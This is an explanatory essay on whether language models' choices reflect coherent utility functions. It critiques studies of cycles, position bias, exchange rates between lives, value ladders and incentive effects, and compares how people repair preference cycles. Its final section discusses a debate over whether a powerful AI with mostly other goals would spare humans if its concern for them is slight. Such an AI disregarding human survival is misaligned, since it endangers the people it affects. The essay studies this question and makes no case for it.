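Three measures improved as MMLU accuracy rose. Larger models had more confident preferences, meaning choice probabilities further from one half. In randomly sampled triples, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent that flips coins. The fitted utility also became more accurate on pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy here measures only whether the utility predicts the direction of each preference, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one.

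The researchers then looked for evidence of a utility outside these choices. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utility. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

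The gambles and open questions are useful because they test whether the utility can predict something new. The probes are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the researchers trained them on the choices used to fit the utility. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, a probe will predict them badly even if the model represents the outcomes clearly.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depend on how they asked the question. They translated it into six other languages, reworded it, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed it after long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. The checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether small models are equally stable.

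High correlations can also hide changes in near-even preferences. Suppose the outcomes' utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The utilities from two wordings would have a correlation of 0.98, yet two outcomes whose utilities differ by 0.1 before noise would switch order between the wordings 43% of the time.

### When a model always answers "A"

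Even the most capable models in the study sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped. On these pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose.

The best example of an order effect is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, regardless of order. At $3,000, it answered "A" both times, so its choice depended on the order. Across many models, averaging the results from the two orders also made the fitted utility more accurate on held-out pairs.

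This is good evidence that position matters most when two options are close, as Buchanan and Foster found with investments, but weaker evidence of indifference. If coming first adds 3 to an option's log-odds and the model prefers the car by 1, it will answer "A" 98% of the time when the car comes first and 88% of the time when the money does. Averaging the two orders gives the car 55%, which understates the preference, because without the position effect the model would pick the car 73% of the time. Averaging would still improve the fit, because a utility cannot represent position.

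A more direct test would offer "no preference" as a third answer, as Regenwetter and colleagues suggested for people. The case for indifference would be much stronger if the model chose "no preference" between the car and $3,000 but not between the car and $10,000.

The distinction between a small preference and none affects the study's best-known results, its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different numbers of people or things, and fitted the utility of N units as a × ln N + b, with separate a and b for each kind. From these curves they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

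A large exchange rate can come from a near-even preference. Suppose that, for a Bradley–Terry agent, saving ten times as many people from either of two groups adds only 0.20 to the utility. If the agent picks the first group over an equal number from the second in 55% of trials, its exchange rate is ten to one. If saving ten times as many people adds 2.2, the same exchange rate corresponds to a 90% preference. So the rate alone doesn't show how strongly the model favors one group, or whether it would still favor that group if it could answer that the two were equal.

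### Fewer cycles with the same ordering

The study's three main measures can all improve without any change in what a model prefers. Suppose a Bradley–Terry agent gives A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If we ask about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as coin flips would. The table shows the effect of multiplying all three scores by the same number.

| Scores of A, B, C | A over B, and B over C | Single choices that agree with A, B, C | Samples that form a cycle |
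|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 55% | 57% | 24% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 78% | 13% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 88% | 91% | 2.8% |
| 8, 4, 0 | 98% | 99% | 0.06% |

The agent ranks the options A, B, C in every row. Its majority choices contain no cycle at the start, so there is nothing to repair. Its answers become more consistent only because it follows its ordering more reliably.

A researcher could produce the same improvement in a single model by lowering its temperature. When a model answers with one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds between the two answers by ten, which would move the agent from the first row of the table to the third. Training can have a similar effect, since a β of 0.1 raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power.

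However, choosing more decisively doesn't remove a cycle from the majority choices. The running example gives a cycle in 40% of single samples, and multiplying its log-odds by ten raises this to 88%, because the agent follows its cycle more reliably. A model that chooses decisively and still has a cycle rate below 1%, as the largest models in the study do, must therefore have few strong cycles. This doesn't show that the smaller models had such cycles and the larger ones got rid of them.

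One test is to compare each model's cycle rate with the rate its own fitted utility predicts. For the first agent in the table, both rates are 24%, so its cycles are only noise. For the running example, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 22%, well below the actual 40%. If small models resemble the first agent, increasing size makes choices less noisy. If they resemble the running example, larger models differ from them in which options they prefer.

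A simpler objection to the trend is that the method works better on larger models. A small model may not understand two long descriptions, or may have trouble matching its preference to the right letter. Its answers would then be close to random even if it responded consistently to the same outcomes in another setting. Using MMLU to measure capability makes this harder to rule out, because MMLU also uses lettered answers. A model that handles lettered options badly will do worse on both MMLU and the preference questions.

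Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show how one agent changes its mind. Mazeika and colleagues did compare one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after training it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the new preferences came from the assembly, so the result is little evidence of which preferences the model would have given up by itself.

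### Choosing a task and then doing it

A question about kayaks and asteroids has no consequences for the model that answers it, so Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. The most capable models were GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. One experiment used 200 Quora-style questions, and another used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from various occupations.

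The models had clear preferences. Nearly all of them most preferred a set of questions the researchers had written to prompt the kind of reflective essay models produce when told to write about anything. They also favored explaining concepts, and avoided product recommendations and ethical judgments.

Wang and colleagues divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and compared questions only within a group, which gives 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. A model choosing at random would make about 600 of those triples cyclic. Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability, tended to have fewer cycles. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Six other capability measures, including people's votes in blind comparisons between chatbots, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82, so the trend isn't just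 a product of MMLU's format.

Part of it comes from the order of the options. The researchers randomized the order of each pair but counted cycles in the raw choices, without adjusting for any preference for the first or second option. Some models had a very strong preference for one position. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, would pick the first of two equally attractive work tasks at odds of 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected on average.

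The agent with scores of 4, 2 and 0 has a cycle rate of 2.8% when position has no effect. If coming first multiplies an option's odds by ten and the order of each pair is random, the rate rises to 12%. As the effect of position grows, the rate approaches 25%, because the agent's choices come to depend only on the random order.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had strong position effects, which they defined as picking the same position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive.

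| Correlation of capability with cycle rate | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models left after the exclusion | 14 | 13 |
| Pearson correlation (p-value) | −0.60 (0.02) | −0.25 (0.42) |
| Rank correlation (p-value) | −0.43 (0.13) | −0.22 (0.48) |

The result for questions is weaker but in the same direction, so the replication supports the original trend there. For work tasks, little correlation remains, but a moderate one could easily go undetected with 13 models, so whether the trend holds there is still an open question.

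Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because, they argue, cyclic choices are incoherent whether position or an inconsistent utility causes them. That is reasonable if the question is how a deployed model will behave. The cause matters more for preference repair, because position effects and inconsistent utilities call for different remedies. A model whose cycles come from position can become consistent by ignoring the order of the options, without giving up any preference between them.

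Preference strength also rose with capability, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. The researchers measured strength from Bradley–Terry scores after removing the effect of position. As the table of scaled scores shows, stronger preferences alone would lead to fewer cycles, so preference strength and the frequency of cycles may be two measurements of the same change.

### Utilities that grow alike

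Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also have utilities more similar to one another. They compared every pair of models by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. As capability rose, this similarity increased, and the spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores fell. They suggest that overlapping training data is the main cause.

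There is more than one way to remove a cycle, so models could become consistent without arriving at the same utility. If their utilities also become more alike, something besides consistency must explain it, such as the text they all learn from or the way companies train them to behave.

Less noise could also make fitted utilities look more alike. Suppose two models have identical true utilities, and the fit adds independent errors to each. If the errors have the same variance as the true utilities, the two sets of fitted utilities will have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors have a ninth of that variance, the correlation will be 0.9. Reducing the noise would therefore make the models appear to converge, even though their preferences were identical from the start.

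Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. On work tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with weaker models, and stronger models with stronger ones. If all the models had the same true utilities and differed only in noise, a weak model should agree more with a strong model than with another weak one, because the strong model's utilities would contain less error. The weak and strong models therefore seem to have somewhat different preferences.

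Models also agreed more about questions than about work tasks. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for the ten categories of question and 0.53 for the nine industries the work tasks came from. It was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual tasks.

### Value ladders

Philosophers have pointed out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is often easy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, propose a harder test, in which the researcher improves one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to the original, it should also prefer the improved version to B.

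They took outcomes from the set used by Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. For instance, in a ladder about a recession, the recession would get milder with each step. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people checked them and revised 35, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was a clear improvement. 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

Each version was then compared with each of 30 fixed outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every combination of a ladder and a fixed outcome. A curve passes if the rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives the results for the models tested with reasoning both off and on.

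| Curves that never fall | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six cases, by a large amount for the GPT-5.4 models and only slightly for Nemotron and Opus. Size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the smaller model's values more coherent, and they say it makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

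A falling curve can occur with or without a cycle. If a model picks step 5 over step 4, picks step 4 over a fixed outcome in 60% of trials, and picks step 5 over the same outcome in only 40%, its majority choices form a cycle. If those two rates are instead 90% and 80%, its majority choices rank step 5 first, step 4 second and the fixed outcome last, without a cycle. These choices still violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no Bradley–Terry utility can match them.

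Giving each outcome its own variance, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would rarely explain a fall either. If A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, such a model requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of those two win rates. Suppose a language model picks step 5 over step 4 in 97% of trials. The win rate against a fixed outcome can then fall from step 4 to step 5 only if it was above 97% or below 3% at step 4. A real fall in the middle of a curve would therefore count against both kinds of utility.

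### Whether noise could cause the falls

With 20 trials per point, random variation can easily make a rising curve fall somewhere. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a perfect curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a model's true rates and its trials were independent, the observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time.

The experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so its trials vary much less than in this calculation. But the test is so strict that a few stray answers can change the result. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick each version of an outcome over some alternative. If it always picks the outcome, the curve is flat and passes. If it picks the outcome in 99.9% of independent trials, the curve passes 89% of the time. At 99%, the curve passes only 31% of the time.

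Models whose answers never vary therefore score high, even if they don't respond to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and Ajayi and colleagues report that its average curves were notably flat. Their statistical test for an upward trend detected one in only 58% of its curves with reasoning on, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a detectable upward trend in 86% of its curves, though only 25.3% never fell. Across the 16 configurations, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.54.

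The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers calculated its answers from the model's log-probabilities instead of collecting "A" or "B" answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a fall of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to fail. This makes the base model hard to compare with the others, whose repeated identical answers produce many ties.

Ajayi and colleagues give reasons to think the failures are more than noise. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually identify the improvements. A statistical model fitted to four fifths of the data also predicted the rest much better when it included which step each choice involved. These results show that the steps affect the models' choices, but they don't show that the falls would recur in a repeat of the experiment.

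They also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the share of curves that passed without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. But noise needn't affect all subjects equally, since a model's choices will vary more where the options are close. The number of ladders also differed by subject, with three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and only one for religion, another low-scoring subject.

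Repeating the trials for the curves that fall would help show whether the reversals are real. If a step consistently beats its neighbor but does worse than that neighbor against the same outcome, the model has a real inconsistency that high overall accuracy can hide. Without those repeated trials, the pass rate is better evidence that small reversals are common than that the models have no stable ordering. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates, so the reversals tend to be small compared with the overall trend.

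The score also does not show that coherence is unrelated to size, because it combines consistency, decisiveness and sensitivity to improvement. A larger model could gain on one of these while losing on another.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A utility can also predict choices well without predicting how hard a model works for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a Thurstonian utility to seven models' choices in each of four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The 28 utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

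At an accuracy of 0.944, the utility mispredicts about one in 18 held-out preferences. This accuracy may also be easier to achieve than it sounds, because outcomes in three of the domains include the number saved, and a rule that favored larger numbers might predict many of the choices. The policy domain has no such numbers, and its average accuracy of 0.921 was the lowest of the four.

Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, technical incident report, or translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better, without knowing which outcome was at stake.

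The researchers also tested three other prompt changes to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong request for effort against ordinary request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
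| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These shares exclude ties. The preferred outcome made no detectable difference, and the interval rules out an average effect anywhere near as large as that of directly requesting effort. None of the 28 combinations of model and task improved reliably on its own, whereas 25 did with the direct request.

Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Offering to save 1,000 human lives worked no better than offering nothing. There was also no effect when the models could reason before writing their essays. Asking for effort improved the texts when offering a preferred outcome did not, so the models weren't already doing their best.

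Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. That conclusion is well supported for the kind of incentive they tested, but the fitted preferences may still affect behavior. A company may train a model to write equally well for every sponsor, regardless of its preferences. The model might also treat the promised funding as fictional.

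The results for harmful outcomes suggest that a consequence can sometimes affect the quality of a model's work. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the models wrote worse texts for these causes than when no outcome was at stake. But the researchers chose these outcomes because companies had probably trained the models against them, not on the basis of each model's fitted utility. The effect may therefore come from training against harmful requests rather than from the models' general ranking of outcomes.

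A fitted utility may therefore generalize to some behaviors but not others. It predicted other choices between outcomes in this experiment and in that of Mazeika and colleagues, whose largest models also tended to answer open questions with their highest-utility option. It did not predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

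## Testing whether a fitted ordering predicts how an agent revises its choices

When people see that their choices form a cycle, most of them agree to change something. The experiments that found this don't show whether people end up with the ordering that a fitting method would have picked, and nobody has yet followed a language model closely enough to check. The belief that a fit predicts repair therefore rests mainly on an argument, which has four premises:

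1. The agent's present choices come from a single ordering, plus errors.
2. Pressure towards consistency removes the errors.
3. The agent changes as little as possible along the way.
4. The fitting method's loss (the quantity it minimizes) measures the amount of change.

If all four conditions hold, the agent ends at the fitted ordering, and it might also get there if only some of them hold. An agent with a hidden ordering would reach that ordering as its errors disappeared, so the method would only have to recover it. An agent with no hidden ordering could still end at the fitted one if it changed its choices as little as possible, by the same measure of change that the method uses.

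### What people do when they see their own cycles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. One rule was transitivity. If participants picked lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would automatically choose A over C for them, unless they had declined it and kept that choice for themselves. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, which for transitivity meant choosing C over A, to check whether people would accept any rule they were offered.

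Of the participants, 83% accepted transitivity and 11% accepted its opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries selected because they tend to produce violations, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity violated it. Finally, they saw the rule next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| What participants did about the conflict | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Its opposite (22 conflicts) |
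|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to follow the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

People mostly repaired their choices to fit transitivity, and nobody repaired theirs to fit the rule that creates cycles. The table does not show which choice in a cycle people gave up, and Nielsen and Rehbeck say they did not design the experiment to compare original and revised lottery choices in detail. Reaching consistency is also easy, because six of the seven ways to change at least one choice in a three-way cycle leave a consistent ordering.

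The result for transitivity has held up better than most of the others. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data with methods that account for each person giving several answers. Of the six rules in the study, only transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives still led people to revise their choices more often than the opposite rules did. Independence says that a person who picks an option from three should also pick it from any two of the three that include it. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people, but tested only independence, because too few people both accept and break the opposite of transitivity to allow a comparison.

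In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report a larger body of evidence on cycles. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between retirement investments, and 237 of the students returned two to four weeks later for a second session. Students compared every pair of five investment plans in each of three formats, which showed the plans as full decision trees, two-stage lotteries or simple lotteries. When a student's choices within a format formed a cycle, the computer listed the plans involved and asked whether the student would like to rank them. Students could decline by choosing "I do not want to rank these options!"

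The students who attended both sessions faced 591 of these cycles and resolved 72.9% of them by giving a ranking. The share of their sets of choices that contained a cycle fell from 38.1% at the start to 5.3% at the end of the second session. They fixed only 46.0% of conflicts between formats, such as preferring one plan in the decision tree and another in the simple lottery. When asked, as a control, to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't just changing whatever they were asked about.

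Both experiments therefore tested transitivity specifically, but we can't tell from the share of cycles resolved or the drop in cycles whether the rankings were the nearest ones. A student who broke a three-way cycle by picking one of the six rankings at random would overturn just one choice, the fewest possible, half the time.

The Cornell data could support a rough test. Each student compared the same two plans in three formats, so a researcher could treat the formats as three trials and count a preference as stronger if it appeared in all three. The researcher could then use Kemeny's rule to predict which choice each student would drop.

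### Whether there was an ordering to find

If each student had one stable ordering hidden by errors, and reconsideration removed those errors, the final choices from the two sessions should agree almost completely. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, 72.5% of choices agreed before reconsideration and 77.7% after.

If each student had one fixed ordering and made errors at the same rate on every pair, an agreement of 72.5% would imply an error rate of about 16%, and 77.7% a rate of about 13%. By this measure the students had removed few of their errors, even though nearly all their cycles were gone. A better explanation is that many of them settled on a somewhat different consistent ordering in each session. Their preferences may also have changed in the weeks between. Benjamin and colleagues read the increase in agreement more favorably, as a sign that students were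 moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. Across all students, including those who faced different amounts, agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each student has a stable attitude to risk, and random error shifts it from one question to the next. The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while the average attitude to risk showed no clear change. Students did choose riskier plans more often as they revised. Under the model, this happened because most students were willing to take the risks on offer, so their errors made them look more cautious than they were. A fit to the first choices that separated preference from error would have predicted the direction of these revisions. This is the best evidence that a fit can predict repair, but it concerns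 a group average, and Benjamin and colleagues caution that it depends on the model being right.

In 45.7% of the cases where students resolved a conflict between formats, they said that they had made a mistake at first. In another 38.4%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably count both answers as support for consistency, but only the first fits a model of an ordering plus errors. A fit to a student's early choices cannot recover a preference that the student formed later.

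### The case for the nearest ordering

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, the economists Apesteguia and Ballester give a more general defense of the nearest ordering, based on what they call the swaps index. For each choice from a menu, they count the options that a candidate ordering ranks above the chosen one. Picking the second-best of ten options counts as one swap, and picking the worst counts as nine. The swaps preference is the ordering with the lowest average count, and the index is that average. The count is meant to measure how much welfare the person lost by passing over better options.

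With only two options on each menu, each choice needs at most one swap, so the index is the share of trials in which the choice contradicts the ordering. In the running example, with equal trials per pair, the swaps preference is again the Kemeny ordering A, B, C, and the index is 85/300, or 0.28.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference is the person's true preference under a wide range of models in which people make mistakes. For choices between two options, this works if the person picks the truly better option in each pair more than half the time. With enough trials, the majority choices are then all correct, so they can't form a cycle, and the nearest ordering is the true one. The guarantee therefore covers cycles that appear because there were too few trials, but not the running example, where the choice probabilities themselves form a cycle.

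In a University of Zurich working paper, Lu and Netzer extend the index to consumers who divide a budget between goods. They find that the result still holds under a condition that some models of imperfect choice satisfy and others violate.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious rule, which Apesteguia and Ballester discuss. It ranks one option above another only if the agent never picks the second when the first is available. In the running example, the agent sometimes picks each option over each of the others, so the rule ranks none of them.

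In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, proposed instead to build a utility function out of a person's "partial preferences", the comparisons people make when they imagine one thing changing and everything else staying the same. His method would weight and combine these comparisons, taking into account what the person thinks about their own preferences. Armstrong accepted that this would involve many debatable decisions, and aimed for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one.

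His approach can produce an ordering other than the nearest one. The coffee drinker has two partial preferences, one for sweetness and one for less sugar. If sweetness has the greater weight, the synthesis ranks more sugar above less, which reverses two of her three choices. A researcher who sees only the choices cannot find this ordering, because it depends on how much weight each of her reasons has.

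Both approaches try to find out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of thinking. They argue that economists who reconstruct a person's error-free preferences implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a person whose psychology gets in the way, so that removing the faulty psychology would leave the inner agent's preferences. For the ornament shopper, this would mean that a ranking of the three boxes lies behind her attention to red, green and blue balls. But without her way of comparing the boxes, she may have no preference among them.

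*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purified preferences don't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and bases purified preferences on the second. Structural rationality roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. This makes preference repair sensible even for someone with no hidden ordering. It is less help in predicting how that person will revise their choices, because the orderings A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A are all equally coherent.

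### Whether repair changes as little as possible

Pressure towards consistency is too weak and selective to support the argument. Participants who wanted a rule to choose for them broke it about as often as participants who didn't want this (30% and 24% of the time, across all six rules). Tiredness may also make people less likely to revise. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

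The effect also faded between sessions. The Cornell students averaged 1.1 cyclic sets out of three when they first arrived, 0.1 at the end of the first session, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Some of this pressure also came from the experimenters. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of studies have asked whether people see such violations as mistakes, and that the two main methods both involve some "education" or "preaching". Before any of this, 54.4% of the returning students had said they could imagine having cyclic preferences between three prizes.

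One kind of inconsistency did not become less common. Students sometimes chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe alternative. The rate was 13.9% at the start of the study and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this could be a real preference for some people rather than an error.

Students also seem to have repaired their choices one problem at a time. In each session, they reconsidered conflicts between formats, then ranked the plans in any cycles, and then repeated both steps. Over the two sessions, they faced an average of 1.7 cycles on the first pass and 0.8 on the second. Refusals to rank accounted for fewer than 0.7 cycles per person in total, so students must have created some of the second-pass cycles while fixing conflicts between formats. Someone minimizing the total number of changes would have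 considered all the conflicts together.

Where such a process ends can depend on where it begins, as with Gustafsson's Revision Approach.

### What counts as a small change

Even an agent that changes as little as possible may measure change differently from the fitting method. The coffee drinker, for instance, may find it easier to drop her rule about sugar than to reverse one choice and keep the rule everywhere else.

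For an AI system, the training process determines which changes are easy. Suppose an agent makes the choices in the running example, developers train it to be more consistent, and training can adjust the log-odds of each choice separately. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments in whatever direction lowers a penalty fastest. One possible penalty is the square of the total log-odds around the cycle, which starts at 3.78. Each choice contributes to the total in the same way, so gradient descent lowers all three log-odds by the same amount, and the agent ends at the HodgeRank scores. Another possible penalty is the probability that a single set of three answers forms a cycle.

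| Penalty | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| Squared log-odds total, at the end of training | 72% | 53% | 74% |
| Probability of a cycle, when the majority cycle disappears | 90% | 79% | 50% |

At the start, the second penalty puts more than five times as much pressure on the choice of C over A as on the choice of A over B. This is because a choice near 50% responds most easily, and because the other two choices make it part of a cycle. If training continues, the agent picks A over C more and more often, while its rate of choosing B over C never falls below about 68%.

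Both penalties lead to A, B, C, so a researcher interested only in the order would have been right with either method. For choice probabilities, HodgeRank would be an exact forecast under the first penalty and a bad one under the second. The fit works as a model of repair when its loss matches what training does. (Real networks use the same parameters for many choices, so training can't adjust each one separately, and changing one preference may move others that have nothing to do with the cycle.)

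### The missing test on language models

Larger language models have fewer preference cycles and more similar utilities, and reasoning often improves their consistency. None of this shows how a model revises its preferences. A large model is a separate system from a small one and may never have had the small model's cycle, even during training.

A direct test would follow one model:

1. Take an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and ask it about every pair many times, in both orders.
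2. Fit each method to the answers, and write down which choices the method expects to reverse.
3. Ask a later checkpoint the same questions, and count how many of the forecasts were right.

Two earlier examples, the one without a cycle and the one with three Zs, would be better starting points than the running example. The main methods make different predictions for those two, but all predict the same reversal in the running example.

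| Early choices | Kemeny | Bradley–Terry | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 90%, B over C 80%, C over A 55% | C over A reverses | C over A reverses | C over A reverses |
| A over B 51%, A over C 51%, B over C 99% | Nothing reverses | A over B reverses | Nothing reverses |
| X over Y 90%, six 65% preferences involving the Zs | X over Y reverses | X over Y reverses | X over Y stays, three 65% preferences reverse |

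This test can easily give a misleading success, because near-even preferences reverse more often than strong ones for reasons unrelated to consistency. If an agent picks C over A 55% of the time and never changes, the majority in a fresh set of 20 trials will still favor A about 25% of the time. Training also changes preferences for many reasons. If it adds an independent random shift to the log-odds of each choice, with a standard deviation of 1, a 55% preference reverses 42% of the time, an 80% preference 8% and a 90% preference 1%. Kemeny's rule would then seem to predict the reversals in most of the cycles that disappeared, even though nothing had pushed the agent towards consistency.

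To test whether an agent reverses preferences to become more consistent, a researcher should compare near-even preferences inside and outside cycles. If it does, a 55% preference that completes a cycle should reverse more often than a 55% preference that agrees with the agent's other choices. The researcher should also count new cycles, since random shifts create cycles as well as remove them.

Even this can't rule out every other explanation, because a later checkpoint has been trained on more text and has had more training in what to say. Andrews mentions a study by Chandak and colleagues in which training models to forecast real events made their probabilities more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. The models had become better informed. A preference could become more consistent for a similar reason, for instance if the later training included information about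 what one of the options involves.

Testing a single checkpoint avoids the problem of new training. The researcher fits an ordering to the answers the model gives without reasoning, then uses it to predict the answers the model gives after reasoning. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, which found that models satisfied the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. To test the ordering, we would also need to know which choices changed and whether it predicted those changes.

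The experiment closest to those on people would show a model its own three answers and ask it to reconsider. It would need a control like the one at Cornell, with sets of answers that are already consistent, because a model might change any answer that a user questions. The study should also vary the order in which the answers appear, because the model may drop whichever comes last. If a model reverses exactly one choice in each three-way cycle, guessing would identify the reversed choice a third of the time.

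None of the language model studies described so far makes forecasts of this kind, but most record at least some of the data needed to do so.

### A small concern for humans

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued online about whether a powerful AI system that mostly wanted other things might still spare humans because it cared about them slightly. Christiano thought this was a serious possibility because keeping humans alive might take only a tiny share of the system's resources. Soares doubted that a slight concern would take the form of giving existing humans what they want. If the system's preferences also contain cycles, it is unclear whether a slight concern for humans would survive the repair of those cycles.

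A concern for sparing humans would easily survive repair if it were an ordinary small term. Suppose it adds 0.08 to the log-odds of choosing any plan that spares humans, as recyclable packaging did for goods in an earlier example. A term like this fits into a consistent utility function and creates no cycle, so repair doesn't require the system to drop it. If the system becomes more decisive and all its log-odds grow tenfold, this term grows to 0.8. Between two otherwise equal plans, the probability of choosing the one that spares humans would then rise from 52% to 69%.

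The concern is more fragile if it works like the coffee drinker's rule about sugar. A system might choose among three plans: a full plan that leaves humans plenty of land, a partial plan that leaves them some, and a bare plan that leaves them none. The system gives up a little with each step up, and it hardly notices the loss from one step. It picks the full plan over the partial one 52% of the time, and the partial plan over the bare one 52% of the time. But it does notice the loss from two steps, and picks the bare plan over the full one 90% of the time.

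| Method | Ordering, best first | What happens to the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, ranked pairs | Tie between partial, bare, full and bare, full, partial | One of the two slight preferences survives |
| Bradley–Terry, equal trials | Bare, partial, full | Both slight preferences reverse, to 37% |

Bradley–Terry predicts that the concern disappears, while Kemeny's rule predicts that half of it remains but doesn't determine which half. Separate coefficients for cost and land wouldn't help, because among these three plans, one that uses more land always costs more.

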